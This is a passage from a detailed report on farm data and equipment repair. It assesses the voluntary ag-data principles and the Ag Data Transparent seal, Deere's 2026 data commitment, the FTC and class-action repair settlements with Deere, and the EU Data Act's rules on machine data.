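Under the portability principle, farmers could retrieve their data for use in other systems, but only "within the context of the agreement and retention policy", so a contract could narrow the right. The principle set no file format or deadline, and it excluded data that the company had already anonymised or pooled.

Providers were also supposed to remove, destroy and return a farmer's original data on request or after an agreed period. The announcement, as Grassi reported it, promised removal from the provider and from any third party that had received the data. The principle itself covers only removal from the farmer's account, not copies held by a dealer or a partner company.

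The strictest passage barred a provider from selling or disclosing a farm's data to a third party unless that party first accepted the same terms in a binding agreement. Farmers also had to be told of a sale in advance and given the chance to opt out. These rules applied only to "non-aggregated" data, so companies could still sell pooled data. MPR News reported that farmers could keep their data out of larger collections, but none of the thirteen principles clearly gives them that right.

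Finally, the principles said that providers should not use the data for unlawful or anti-competitive activities, such as speculating in commodity markets. Thatcher called this one of the easiest issues to settle, because the companies had already concluded that such trading would be illegal. The companies therefore gave up little by agreeing to it. The signatories did not address how seed dealers might use a farm's yields to set prices.

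### How a company earns the seal

The Farm Bureau's tool opened in 2016 (Sanderson, Wiseman and Poncini, *What's behind the ag-data logo*, 2018). The tool became Ag Data Transparent, whose seal certifies a particular product or platform.

Under Ag Data Transparent's *Master Services Agreement* (2023), a company pays a fee of $2,500, $5,000 or $7,500, depending on its revenue, then answers a standard set of questions about its data contracts and supplies links to them. Anyone must be able to read those contracts online without logging in, which helps farmers who want to compare terms before buying.

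Next, the administrator checks the answers against the contracts for accuracy, transparency and completeness. If something is wrong, the company can correct its answers, rewrite its contracts or withdraw. If the administrator approves, the answers go on the Ag Data Transparent website within seven days, and the company may display the seal. The company has to renew each year for half the original fee, and should resubmit its contracts if it makes changes to them that render an answer inaccurate.

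The administrator is Todd Janzen, the farm lawyer who testified to Congress in 2017, and his firm does the evaluations. In PrecisionAg's *Commodity Classic Q&A*, he said a company can use the seal if its policies match its answers. He also said that a number of his clients were precision agriculture companies and that he wrote their privacy policies and terms of use. He therefore knows these contracts well, but he also has a potential conflict of interest. The organisation's board offers some protection. It includes technology companies, but a majority of the farmer-led organisations must approve any significant decision, according to Ag Data Transparent.

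The administrator reviews documents but does not audit what a company does with the data on its servers. The agreement also gives farmers no remedy. Ag Data Transparent can go to court over misuse of its seal, and its board can expel a company that acts against the organization's mission. A farmer whose provider breaks a published promise must rely on the provider's own contract or persuade a consumer protection agency that the promise was deceptive.

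The Ag Data Transparent certification had ten questions at first and eleven from January 2021. LexBlog's *Ag Data Transparent 11 Certification Questions* (2021) lists a new opening question about who the provider is and who uses the product, and another about whether users can opt out of pooled data sets that other users can see. The revised form also includes a question about whether the company intends to sell pooled data without users' consent. A company that offers no opt-out can still get the seal. Precision Farming Dealer's *Ag Data Transparent Updates for 2021* gives the reasoning: "What matters is that users know their options for sharing data when signing up."

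### A certified product with two noes

In its entry for Operations Center, for example, John Deere answered yes to seven of the nine yes-or-no questions on the older ten-question form. These included whether it asks for consent before giving other companies access to customers' data and whether customers can retrieve their data.

Deere answered no on ownership and on whether its agreements addressed what would happen to the data if another business bought the company. Deere had signed the 2014 principles, the best known of which concerns ownership. The product still got the seal because Deere's answers were accurate.

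One of Deere's yes answers would have misled a farmer who did not read the explanation. Deere answered yes when asked whether its agreements established how long it would keep a customer's original data, but its explanation only describes how customers can request deletion and gives no retention period.

The seal still has some value. A farmer who reads the entry learns in a few minutes that Deere's contracts don't address two important matters, which would otherwise take an evening of reading the terms and conditions. IL Corn's *Ag Data Transparent* describes different approaches to data as equally valid under the organisation's standards, provided farmers understand which one they are accepting. However, most people who see a seal don't click on it to read the entry.

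The wording that accompanies the seal makes this worse, because certified companies may state that they have been "evaluated for transparency and compliance" with the industry's principles. When Deere announced its certification in February 2018, it said that the seal verified compliance with core principles for "ag-data ownership, consent and privacy", as Sanderson and colleagues quote it, although Deere's published answer on ownership was no.

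### The 2024 revision

In 2023 Ag Data Transparent formed a committee to update the principles, and its members adopted the new version unanimously. The introduction says members should "strive" to put the principles into their contracts but that doing so is not mandatory (Ag Data Transparent (2024)).

Some of the changes help farmers. Providers should now return data in a usable format within a reasonable time. They should build anonymised data sets so that nobody can identify an individual farm, and get consent before using remote devices to collect data. Farmers should be able to stop collection at any time, without the 2014 exception for "appropriate ongoing obligations".

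Other changes replaced a duty to do something with a duty to explain it. Under the 2014 version, providers were supposed to delete and return a farmer's data on request. Under the 2024 version, they should explain what rights the farmer has to request deletion, and a provider could comply by explaining that there are none. The ownership principle now allows a provider to take ownership or control of the data if the contract says how and when. The principles used to say that a company "will not" change a contract without agreement, and now say that farmers "should have the opportunity to consent".

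The revision also dropped the 2014 limits on selling a farm's data. A provider no longer has to bind the recipient to its own terms or warn farmers in advance, as long as the disclosure is consistent with the contract. The revision covers the sale of the company itself, which the original principles had not mentioned, but it allows notice "before or after" the sale, so the buyer may already have the records when farmers are told.

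The revision added that providers should explain whether they will use farm data to train machine learning or AI models. They don't have to let farmers refuse this use, but they should explain whether farmers can opt out of pooled data sets, which may have much the same effect.

Janzen wrote in Ag Data Transparent's *ADT Administrator Shares New Concepts in Updated ADT Core Principles* (2024) that technology contracts had largely failed to become simple and easy to understand, so simple contracts became a separate principle. The revised text recommends putting all data terms into one agreement where possible.

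### Codes in other countries

New Zealand's Farm Data Code, also from 2014, requires disclosure even more plainly than the American seal does. A company has to state what rights it claims in the data, what rights the farmer has, and how it stores, secures and shares the records, but the code grants farmers no particular rights, Sanderson and colleagues explain. The company fills in a compliance checklist and makes a statutory declaration, which it is an offence to falsify, and a review panel assesses the application. The declaration gives the process some legal weight, but the company audits itself, and the researchers thought this might weaken the code's effect. Dairy farmers and the government paid for the scheme at first. By 2018 it had accredited five organisations.

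The *EU code of conduct on agricultural data sharing* followed in April 2018. European associations of farmers, cooperatives, machinery makers and fertiliser producers helped write it. It calls the person who generates the data the "data originator" and requires that person's explicit, informed permission, given by contract, before anyone collects, stores or uses the data. Compliance is voluntary, and the signatories could only encourage others in the food chain to follow the code.

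Australia moved more slowly. The National Farmers' Federation asked the government for at least A$250,000 to start a code, set up a working group in March 2018, and published its Farm Data Code in 2020. Farm Data Principles runs another scheme, which certifies either a whole organisation or particular products. The scheme's first principle is "Your data is your data", and its application form includes a definition of AI.

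All of these codes rely on contracts between farmers and companies. They are meant to help farmers understand better what they are agreeing to, but they mostly let the companies set the terms.

### How many companies took part

About 37 companies pledged to follow the American principles, most of them quickly, but certification took much longer. When the evaluator launched its own website, eight products had the seal, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *New Ag Data Transparency Evaluator Website Launched*. Of the six companies that had signed first, only Beck's Hybrids had a product on the list under its own name. Janzen told a US Senate hearing in November 2017 that nine companies, out of dozens with cloud platforms on the market, had completed certification. By the end of July 2018 there were 13, including Deere, the first equipment manufacturer to be certified.

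By 2024 more than 40 companies had been certified, according to the revision notice published by Precision Farming Dealer (2024). According to the same notice, "many failed to live up to" the original pledge. The notice includes no company names or examples, but the admission is somewhat credible because Ag Data Transparent had good reason to present the principles as a success.

The figure of 40 counts every company that has ever achieved certification. The seal expires each December, so the number holding a current one may be lower. Companies could also get the seal without signing the pledge, so the 40 certifications don't show that all 37 signatories eventually complied. The certified organisations include a non-profit with regulatory powers, the Canadian Seed Growers' Association, which answered the question about a change of ownership by pointing out that it cannot be sold (Ag Data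 Transparent's *Canadian Seed Growers' Association*).

The number of possible members has been falling too. Janzen said in AgWeb's *Closing the Transparency Gap* that there are fewer data companies than before, mostly because of consolidation but also because some closed. Counting companies also gives a start-up with fifty customers the same weight as Deere. The seal's reach would look much greater if measured by acres, since Operations Center and FieldView have both been through the evaluation.

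### What researchers have found

Sanderson and colleagues made the most thorough assessment of these codes. They reviewed the American and New Zealand codes, the certification rules, existing surveys of farmers, and research on self-regulation in other fields. The Australian government and the country's farm research bodies funded the work while Australia was considering its own code.

The researchers found ample evidence that some remedy was needed. In an Australian survey they cite, 47% of producers had no understanding of the data terms they accepted and another 27% had little. More than half had little or no trust in agribusiness to keep their data private. But the researchers concluded that the question of what the codes achieve "remains unanswered".

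They proposed measuring the codes at three levels. The first is membership, which is easy to count but shows little about the codes' effects. The second is whether farmers know about a code and understand their contracts better, which would take surveys and interviews to measure. The third is whether companies behave differently. Using Deere as an example, they asked how, if at all, the principles had led it to improve its practices, but they had no answer.

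The study also offers two explanations for the slow uptake. The first draws on research on voluntary environmental programmes, which suggests that schemes with strict standards rarely have many members because the standards put companies off. This doesn't fit the American seal well, since its standards are lenient, at least on substance, and still only 13 companies had it after two years. The second explanation fits better. The codes appeared before many farmers or companies were asking for them, so a seal would have done little to attract customers.

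They also warn that people can take a seal as approval of more than it tests. In Australia, the National Heart Foundation gave its tick of approval to certain McDonald's meals that met its criteria, and shoppers came to view the tick with suspicion. A farmer who distrusts a company for other reasons might also become suspicious of its data seal.

Later assessments add little. The OECD reviewed laws and industry initiatives in 2020 and cautiously concluded that codes of conduct could help make authorities aware of farmers' priorities. Its sections on the subject drew on a consultancy report by Leanne Wiseman, who co-wrote the 2018 study, so the review is not independent of that study. Janzen has given his judgement as a practitioner several times. Two years after the principles appeared, he complained in Precision Farming Dealer that many technology providers "still do not get it". He has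 seen more of these contracts than almost anyone, but he has published no systematic comparison of them.

### What a comparison would need

To find out whether the seal changed anything, a researcher would need companies' contracts from before and after certification, and contracts from similar companies that never applied. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of certified companies letting farmers delete their data rose from 40% to 80%, while the share among similar uncertified companies rose from 30% to 65% over the same years. The seal would then seem to account for only 5 of the 40 percentage points.

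Even this comparison could overstate or understate the seal's effect. Companies with good contracts have the most reason to apply, which would make the seal look more effective than it is. But uncertified companies may copy the language of certified ones, which would hide part of its effect.

The timing also makes it hard to tell what the principles changed. Deere got its seal in February 2018, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect that May, so companies with European customers were rewriting their privacy terms anyway. Deere had narrowed its telematics terms several months before it signed the principles, so the principles could not have caused that change, although the talks that led to them may have.

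Ag Data Transparent has some of the missing evidence. A contract change that a company makes to fix a problem found in review and get the seal is a direct effect of certification. But the organisation keeps drafts confidential and does not reveal who applied, failed or withdrew. This confidentiality probably encourages companies to apply, but outsiders see only the successes and can't tell how many applicants are turned away. The organisation could publish yearly totals of applications, withdrawals and contract changes without naming anyone.

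Surveys of farmers don't show what the principles achieved. In the Farm Bureau's 2016 poll, two years after the industry promised clear notice, 54% of farmers were unsure whether their contracts allowed companies to share data with third parties. That is a poor result for the notice principle, but nobody knows what the figure would have been without it.

### Deere's ten points

On 1 September 2026, Deere published a Farmer Data Commitment alongside its AI assistant, JD. The announcement (John Deere, 2026) describes the data as belonging to farmers, a change of tone for Deere. But the ten numbered points in John Deere's *Your Farm. Your Data. Your Call* begin with control, and none mentions ownership.

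| Deere's point in 2026 | Closest principle of 2014 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Farmers control their farm data | Farmers own information from their farms | Control in place of ownership |
| 2. Deere does not sell farm data | Sale allowed with notice, an opt-out and a buyer who accepts the same terms | Stronger |
| 3. Deere uses data only as its agreements and policies describe, and announces changes before they take effect | No contract changes without the farmer's agreement | Weaker: notice is enough |
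| 4. Dealers and connected partners must have transparent data practices | Third parties must accept the provider's own terms | Weaker |
| 5. Deere uses farm data and pooled data to deliver measurable value to the farmer | No equivalent | New |
| 6. Farmers choose which third parties receive their data | Explicit consent to access and use | Similar, but only for third parties |
| 7. Farmers can stop the flow to third parties at any time | Farmers can halt collection itself, subject to ongoing obligations | Narrower |
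| 8. Deere does not use farm data for commodity trading or speculation | Providers should not do so | Firmer wording |
| 9. Farmers should receive clear value from their data | No equivalent | New, with no measure of value |
| 10. Deere will keep listening to farmers and improving its practices | Signatories will continue the dialogue | Similar |

The comparison suggests that two parts of the 2014 agreement have become normal. Deere now says it does not speculate on farm data, and Climate has made a similar promise since 2014. Farmers' right to decide which outside companies see their records is also well established. Deere's second point, a promise not to sell farm data, goes beyond the 2014 text. However, its fifth point distinguishes "your farm data" from "aggregated, anonymized data", so the promise may not cover sales of pooled data.

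Points 6 and 7 give farmers power over everyone except Deere, as the company's data statement already did.

The ten points don't cover portability, deletion, how long Deere keeps data, or what it does after a security breach, all of which were in the 2014 principles. Deere's separate data statement does cover exports and deletion, so customers haven't necessarily lost them. But Deere chose not to include them in its headline promise, although they would matter most to a farmer who wanted to leave.

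The commitment also does not mention training AI models, although Deere released it with an AI product and Ag Data Transparent had been asking providers to address training since 2024. The fifth point allows Deere to use farm data to improve "machine performance and decision-making insights", which could easily include training. A farmer would have to read the underlying agreements to find out whether it does.

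The Next Web's *John Deere launches JD, an AI assistant that answers questions* (2026) points out that much of the list was already a legal duty in Europe, and that Deere did not promise to refrain from using the data to work out a farm's economic situation. The 2014 signatories made no such promise either. Twelve years later, the industry's voluntary texts still don't clearly address the fear that a supplier will set its prices based on what it knows a farm can afford.

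### What defenders can say for the principles

Before 2014 each company described its data in its own way. The seal's questions sort farm data into a few standard categories. Deere divided its data into machine, production and other data, but it also had to state on the form which standard categories it collected, so a farmer could compare its answer with another company's. Janzen conceded in 2024, however, that companies did not universally use or understand terms for the parties involved, such as "business partner" and "ag technology partner", which the original principles had asked them to define.

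The effort also produced a model contract, which Ag Data Transparent wrote for start-ups that wanted to treat data properly but didn't know how. The contract starts from the position that the farmer owns the data, and companies can use the contract for free. The organisation updated it in late 2025 to cover AI, derived data and sustainability records. Janzen told AgWeb that people have downloaded the contract hundreds of times, and in *Ag Data Transparent Definitions Updated* he called it a huge success. Downloads are weak evidence of that, since a lawyer or a student can download a contract without any farmer signing it.

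Writing a clear contract may also help a company work out its own data strategy. According to Precision Farming Dealer's *Ranking the 5 Levels of Ag Data Transparency*, companies that put all their data terms into one agreement usually have a "Eureka moment" in which confusion about data turns into a single strategy. This is plausible, because a company can't tell farmers how long it keeps their records until somebody inside has decided. A count of members would not capture this benefit.

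The best argument for the principles is that they were agreed quickly. The Farm Bureau had a signed text ten months after adopting its policy, while American farmers waited until 2026 for a comparable legal right. At the 2017 Senate hearing, some members of Congress suggested that legislation might be necessary, but no legislation followed for years. If the realistic alternative to a weak code was no code, then public contracts and published answers were an improvement. The Farm Bureau evidently still saw merit in voluntary agreements in 2023, when it signed a memorandum with Deere on repairs.

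Critics reply that the code may have been one reason the law took so long. Sanderson and colleagues quote the criminologist John Braithwaite, who wrote that self-regulation is sometimes a strategy "to give the government an excuse for not doing its job". There is no good way to test this for farm data. Congress leaves many subjects unregulated even when no industry code exists, and some of the farm groups that signed in 2014 might have opposed a statute anyway, because most farmers in the Farm Bureau's survey feared that officials would get their data.

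The voluntary texts may have been useful as drafts for later legislation. By the time legislators took up farm data, the industry had spent a decade working out what a contract should cover, and companies had publicly accepted that farmers should control access to their data and be able to retrieve their records. Companies also find it harder to call a rule unworkable after promising to follow it. The approach has already spread to farm carbon programmes, for which the National Corn Growers Association and Ag Data Transparent created a similar seal. Indigo and Bayer were the first to complete the review, according to Indigo Ag's *National Corn Growers Association and Ag Data Transparent Release Transparency Principles*. But the 2014 principles had no enforcer, so farmers who relied on them had only their contracts to fall back on.

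## Who controls the machine's software after the sale?

Farmers have made more progress on repairs than on data. The data principles are voluntary promises, but lawsuits over repairs have led Deere to agree to terms that a federal court could enforce. The two issues overlap because the electronics that record a harvest also affect who can fix the combine.

Modern tractors and combines contain small computers called electronic control units (ECUs), which run the engine, hydraulics and other systems. The farmer owns the machine but has only a licence to use its software, and the manufacturer controls the tools that can change that software.

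### How software limits repairs

When a sensor reading falls outside its normal range, an ECU stores a fault code. Some codes only warn the driver, while others make the engine lose power or stop. After a repair, someone may have to clear the code, recalibrate the machine and run a test, which requires software that can communicate with the ECU.

According to the law firm Paul Weiss's summary of the government's complaint against Deere, only authorised dealers had the full version of Service ADVISOR, Deere's diagnostic and reprogramming software. Farmers and independent mechanics could get Customer Service ADVISOR, which could not reprogram electronic control units, gave only part of the diagnostic information, and left out Deere's troubleshooting database.

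Many new electronic parts work only after a technician has paired them with the machine by installing the right software. Pairing can deter thieves and prevent a mechanic from installing the wrong version, but it also lets whoever holds the software decide who can finish the repair.

Emission controls can also disable a machine. If a fault in the system that cleans a diesel engine's exhaust goes unrepaired, the engine cuts its own power until the tractor can barely move, a state known as limp mode. Restoring full power may take a software reset as well as a new part.

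Deere can also update a connected machine's software through the modem that uploads the farm's data. This saves a technician's visit, but it also lets Deere change how a machine works years after selling it.

### A breakdown at harvest

Suppose that in October 2024 an electronic control unit (ECU) fails on a farmer's combine. The farmer looks up the code on the display, buys a new ECU from the dealer and installs it. The combine still doesn't run because the new unit lacks the software for that machine.

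A dealer's technician would connect a laptop, identify the combine by its serial number, install the software, calibrate the settings and clear the code. The farmer could do this with the same tool, but Deere supplies it only to dealers, so the farmer has to wait for a technician in the busiest month of the year.

A combine with a 30-foot header clears about 14.5 acres an hour at 4 miles an hour, so a farmer who has to wait two ten-hour days leaves about 290 acres standing. The farmer can probably harvest most of that crop later, but bad weather may ruin some of it.

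One farmer said a Deere dealership had his fertiliser spreader in its shop for 28 days in 2019 (Farm Policy News, *Deere Must Face FTC Right to Repair Lawsuit, Judge Rules*, 2025). A shortage of parts or mechanics can also cause a delay like that, so it isn't clear how much the software contributed. Some farmers hacked their own tractors to get around the software restrictions, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (2026).

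### Machines locked from a distance

In spring 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. CNN reported in May that some of it had been taken more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves could not start the combines because someone with remote access had locked them. The dealer could also track the machines by GPS.

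The lock used on the stolen combines would work just as well on a combine in its owner's hands. Few people would object to locking a stolen machine, but a lender could want the same lock after a missed payment, or a government could demand it during a dispute with another country. A hacker who got into the system might be able to stop many machines at once during planting.

The Melitopol case shows that remote locking works, but not that Deere has locked a paying customer's machine. The American lawsuits concerned repair tools, so they did not settle when a company may lock a machine or whether it must warn the owner first.

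### The 2023 memorandum

In January 2023, Deere and the American Farm Bureau Federation signed a memorandum of understanding on repairs. Deere promised farmers and independent mechanics access to manuals, diagnostic tools and software on "fair and reasonable terms". In return, the Farm Bureau agreed to encourage its state organisations not to support repair laws that went further. Either side could withdraw if Congress or a state passed such a law. The Farm Bureau made similar agreements with CNH, AGCO and other manufacturers later that year.

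The memorandum did not promise farmers everything that dealers had. Deere kept the right to protect trade secrets and to stop users from overriding safety features or emission controls. No regulator checked compliance and there was no penalty for breaking the agreement, so a farmer who couldn't get a tool could do little but complain. Two years later, the government accused Deere of still keeping the full repair tool from farmers.

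404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* criticizes such memorandums more broadly, reporting that the promised tools were often unavailable, worse than the dealers' or unreasonably expensive. Like the 2014 data principles, the memorandum relied on Deere to keep its word. It also discouraged the Farm Bureau from seeking a law that would have bound Deere.

### The government's lawsuit

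The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, and the states of Arizona, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin sued Deere in January 2025, accusing it of monopolising the repairs that require its full software. They argued that Deere also gained other repair work and sold more parts by keeping farmers dependent on dealers for these repairs. The complaint cited internal documents in which Deere treated the restrictions as a way to expand its parts business.

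According to the complaint, farmers also could not use their own labour or their preferred mechanic, and delays kept them from planting, spraying and harvesting on time (DRG News, 2025).

Deere called the suit baseless, according to the Associated Press report *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026). It denied that the way it distributed its tools harmed competition. It also argued that it could not monopolise repair services, which independent dealers provide, because it did not provide them itself.

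Judge Iain Johnston rejected that argument in June 2025 and let the case continue. The legal question was whether Deere could control prices or keep competitors out, and Deere decided who got the software. At that stage he was judging only whether the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation.

A harder question was whether repairs to one brand can be a market of their own. A farmer who dislikes Deere's repair terms can in theory buy another make, though few companies sell combines. Johnston relied on the Supreme Court's 1992 Kodak decision, under which a separate repair market can exist if customers can't work out a machine's lifetime cost when they buy it. He reasoned that even farmers who knew about the restrictions might not have foreseen what they would cost over time.

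Deere launched a repair tool, Operations Center PRO Service, in 2025, while this case and an earlier one brought by farmers were pending. Owners can use it to reprogram some parts themselves. The timing suggests the lawsuits influenced Deere, although the company may have planned the tool anyway.

In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in guidance that the Clean Air Act allows temporary overrides of emission controls for repairs, which weakened one of the manufacturers' reasons for withholding tools. But a farmer whose machine was in limp mode still needed the software to perform the override, and the guidance did not require Deere to supply it.

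### The $99 million class settlement

Farmers had brought their own antitrust lawsuits in 2022. In April 2026, Deere agreed to pay $99 million to settle them and to supply digital repair tools for ten years. It did not admit wrongdoing.

Neeley (2026) reports in *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* that the farmers' expert, Russell Lamb, estimated that Deere's conduct had led them to overpay by $190 million to $387.3 million. The farmers' lawyers therefore told the court that the settlement would recover 26% to 53% of the loss, compared with 5% to 15% in a typical antitrust settlement.

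Farmers would receive much less than that. Lawyers' fees could take up to $45 million and litigation expenses up to $6 million, according to Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026). That would leave about $48 million, or 12% to 25% of the estimated loss, before the cost of running the scheme. Split equally among 200,000 farmers, that is $240 each. 404 Media estimates $395 by assuming much lower legal fees. Farmers who file claims will probably get more than either average, because many others won't file.

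The class could have won far more at trial, since US antitrust law triples damages. Lamb's estimate put the tripled damages between $570 million and $1.16 billion. But the farmers might also have lost. Their lawyers pointed out that the federal appeals court for the region had not yet set a standard for defining the market in cases about repairs to a single brand, so even a victory could have led to years of appeals.

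Each farmer's settlement payment depends on how many hours of dealer labour they paid for between January 2018 and May 2026. Spending on parts doesn't count towards the payment, but farmers who stay in the settlement also give up their claims over parts. Farm Action warns that a farmer who does nothing gets no money and still loses the right to sue over the covered claims.

### The farmers who object

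Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer who had been a lead plaintiff, became the settlement's most prominent opponent. In a 53-page objection, his farm argues that the deal pays too little and would stop farmers from challenging Deere together "for a generation". Willie Cade, a repair campaigner, told 404 Media that the claims process relies on labour records that only Deere holds.

Wilson also raised concerns about the lawyers representing the class. The court found in August that he had provided no evidence of misconduct, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). The court left him free to pursue his objection to the settlement itself.

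In December Wilson complained more specifically that a check of records from his farm and 12 others in six states had turned up missing invoices, duplicate entries and repairs charged to farmers after they had sold the machine. *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wilson asked the court to suspend the deadlines and give farmers at least 90 more days. The fund is fixed, so a duplicate entry for one farmer reduces everyone else's share. Thirteen farms are too few to show how common the errors are, particularly if Wilson chose farms that had reported problems.

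The judge denied the emergency request, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *Judge Denies Farm Challenge to $99M John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (2026), published on 7 December. The settlement still lacks final approval. Johnston approved it provisionally in May and again, with amendments, in August. KMJ (2026) had reported a final hearing date of 29 October, but the hearing is now due on 19 January 2027. Farmers had until 4 December to object or opt out and have until 31 December to file a claim.

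### The order of July 2026

On 8 July the FTC, the five states and Deere asked Johnston to sign an order that would end the government's case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires Deere, for ten years, to offer owners and independent mechanics repair resources equivalent to those its dealers have. These include the means to clear fault codes, reprogram ECUs, reset electronic locks during a repair and get an engine out of limp mode. Farmers can also search Deere's technical manuals, using any AI search functions Deere provides.

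The farmer with the failed ECU could now finish the repair without a technician. By 31 December 2026 Deere also has to make reprogramming and diagnostics work offline, so that farmers can use them in fields without a mobile signal. Farmers with a few Deere models could still have to wait for certain functions. An outside company, which the public version does not name, makes the engines in those models, and Deere needs its approval before giving farmers those functions. Deere has to make its best reasonable efforts to get that approval.

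Deere must offer a new repair tool to farmers once more than half of its US dealer locations have access to it. Ferguson (2026) explains in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that by then a tool is no longer experimental and probably affects competition. If Deere had 1,000 locations, it could apparently give a new tool to 500 of them without offering it to farmers. However, the other 500 dealers would object to losing repair work, so Deere has a commercial reason to give them the tool too.

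The price has to be "fair and reasonable". Dealers' net cost is only one of seven factors in deciding this, though 404 Media describes the price as based on what dealers pay. The other factors include Deere's own costs, competitors' prices, how much customers use the tool and whether they can afford it. Deere might therefore charge farmers more than dealers, though it has to justify its prices to the regulators.

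Deere also has to tell dealers to promote the tools and not to retaliate against customers who repair their own machines. Dealers are mostly independent businesses and did not sign the agreement. They may still consider a customer's location or credit when deciding on service. If a dealer retaliates, the farmer can complain to Deere or the regulators, and Deere has to report the complaints it receives.

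The oversight is much stricter than anything in the 2023 memorandum. *Attorney General Ellison scores win for farmers' right to repair* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, says Deere must report every 60 days until all the promised tools are available, and then every year. According to the law firm Freshfields, the reports must cover prices, complaints and alleged retaliation, and include supporting documents. Regulators can inspect Deere's records and interview its staff. To prove contempt of court, they need only show that a violation is more likely than not, a lower standard than courts usually require for civil contempt. The court can also extend the order if Deere breaks it.

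| | Class settlement | Government order |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $99 million fund for farmers, before fees | $1 million to the five states for costs |
| Repair tools | For ten years | For ten years, longer if Deere violates the order |
| Private lawsuits | Members who stay in give up covered claims | No effect on farmers' claims |
| Who monitors Deere | Mainly the court and the class's lawyers | The FTC, five states and the court |
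| Status | Final hearing on 19 January 2027 | Filed on 8 July 2026, binding as a court order once signed |

404 Media found the government's terms far better for farmers. The difference narrowed the next day, when Deere and the farmers' lawyers told the court that both agreements covered the same repair resources and agreed to interpret that part the same way. The government still has stronger means of enforcing its agreement.

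The order has the force of law only once Johnston signs it, according to the FTC's announcement. The FTC's case page still listed the matter as pending in late July, and it is unclear whether he has signed since. Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. The ten years start when he signs, and Deere then has 30 days to pay the states.

### Why the government settled

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had voted against filing the suit in January 2025. He wrote that the commission's previous majority had interrupted serious settlement talks to get "one more press release on their way out the door". He thinks the settlement gives farmers relief now instead of after more expensive litigation.

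No one can know what the earlier talks would have produced. Deere had less reason to concede before a judge had let the case go forward, so the suit may have improved the terms that Ferguson later praised. However, the order went further than the FTC had asked in the suit, which sought tools for large tractors and combines, and covers all Deere farm equipment that depends on electronics.

In *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair*, Lipton (2026) reports that the agreement also raised questions about why the Trump administration had not gone to trial. Because the case settled, no court has decided whether withholding repair software from customers breaks antitrust law. Deere admitted nothing, and a farmer with a similar complaint against another manufacturer can't rely on a judgment against Deere.

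Deere presented the agreement as a continuation of its own plans. In a statement quoted by Raza, Denver Caldwell, a Deere vice-president, called it "good news for our customers" and for the way they will get support in future. Tsai quotes a *Wired* report from September that PRO Service had only about a thousand daily users. That figure is a poor measure of how many farmers rely on the tool, because they need it only when something breaks. If each customer used it on two days a year, a thousand daily users would mean more than 180,000 customers.

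### Other manufacturers and state laws

The order doesn't bind CNH, AGCO or any other manufacturer. Rob Larew, president of the National Farmers Union, therefore called for a permanent national law to protect every farmer "no matter what state they farm in or what equipment they run" (*FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers*, Farm Policy News, 2026).

Colorado passed the first state law on farm equipment repairs in 2023, three months after Deere's memorandum with the Farm Bureau. The law requires manufacturers, not only Deere, to supply parts, software, tools and manuals to owners and independent mechanics. Unlike the order, it has no ten-year limit, but it protects only people in Colorado.

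Other states are working on repair laws, though many mainly concern consumer electronics. Legislators introduced more than 33 repair bills in the first few weeks of January 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Right to Repair Landscape* (2026). Some would stop manufacturers from using software to block replacement parts, or require repair tools to work offline. The FARM Act, introduced in Congress in October 2025, would give farmers access to parts, software and tools.

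### What the order means for farm data

The order gives farmers access to some machine data for repairs. They can see live and stored readings, the machine's location and its factory configuration. By the end of 2026 they should also receive Deere's Machine Health Insights in nearly real time. This is a gain, because Deere's customers could previously see only some of their machines' data. Independent mechanics get the same access, but Deere may require the owner's consent before a mechanic uses the tools on a machine.

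The order does not decide who owns farm data or limit what Deere does with it. Deere can keep using machine readings to develop products and train models as far as its contracts and other laws allow. The order does not cover yield maps, soil tests or planting records, and it gives farmers no right to delete machine readings or move them to another company's platform. Those rights would have to come from separate data laws.

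The order also doesn't restrict remote disabling. An owner can reset a lock when a repair requires it, but Deere hasn't promised not to lock a machine for other reasons.

Farmers who stop using a dealer will still depend on Deere's software. PRO Service checks who each user is and whether they are authorized to see a particular machine's details, so Deere can presumably tell who is working on which machine. A farmer who replaces an ECU without the dealer's help may still give Deere a record of the repair.

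## What do binding farm data laws change?

Two recent laws cover at least some of the farm data that the Deere repair order leaves out. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of connected products, including cars and combines, a right to the data those products generate. Nebraska's Agricultural Data Privacy Act took effect on 17 July 2026 and is the first US state law to make farmers the owners of their farm data. The European law does more to help farmers get their data and take it elsewhere, while the Nebraska law mainly restricts the sale of farm data.

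### The right to a machine's data in Europe

The EU's Data Act gives data rights to the "user" of a connected product, who may own, rent or lease it. Lawmakers avoided the question of who owns the data. The preamble names agricultural machinery as an example of a connected product. The Act applies to products sold in the EU wherever the manufacturer is based, though most small manufacturers are exempt. As well as tractors, it covers devices such as the GPS collars that Nofence, a Norwegian company, sells for virtual fencing.

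A farmer can ask the "data holder", usually the manufacturer, for any readings the company can easily obtain from the machine. The company has to supply them free of charge and without undue delay, in a common machine-readable format and at the same quality as its own data. Where relevant and technically feasible, it has to supply them continuously and in real time.

Manufacturers must also design machines placed on the EU market after 12 September 2026 so that users can get the data easily by default and, where feasible, directly, without requesting it. Owners of older machines only have the right to request the data.

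Manufacturers still decide much of what data farmers can request. If a sensor's readings never leave the component that produced them, the manufacturer does not have to start storing or transmitting them. It also does not have to keep data forever, so a farmer who waits five years to ask for a yield history may find part of it gone.

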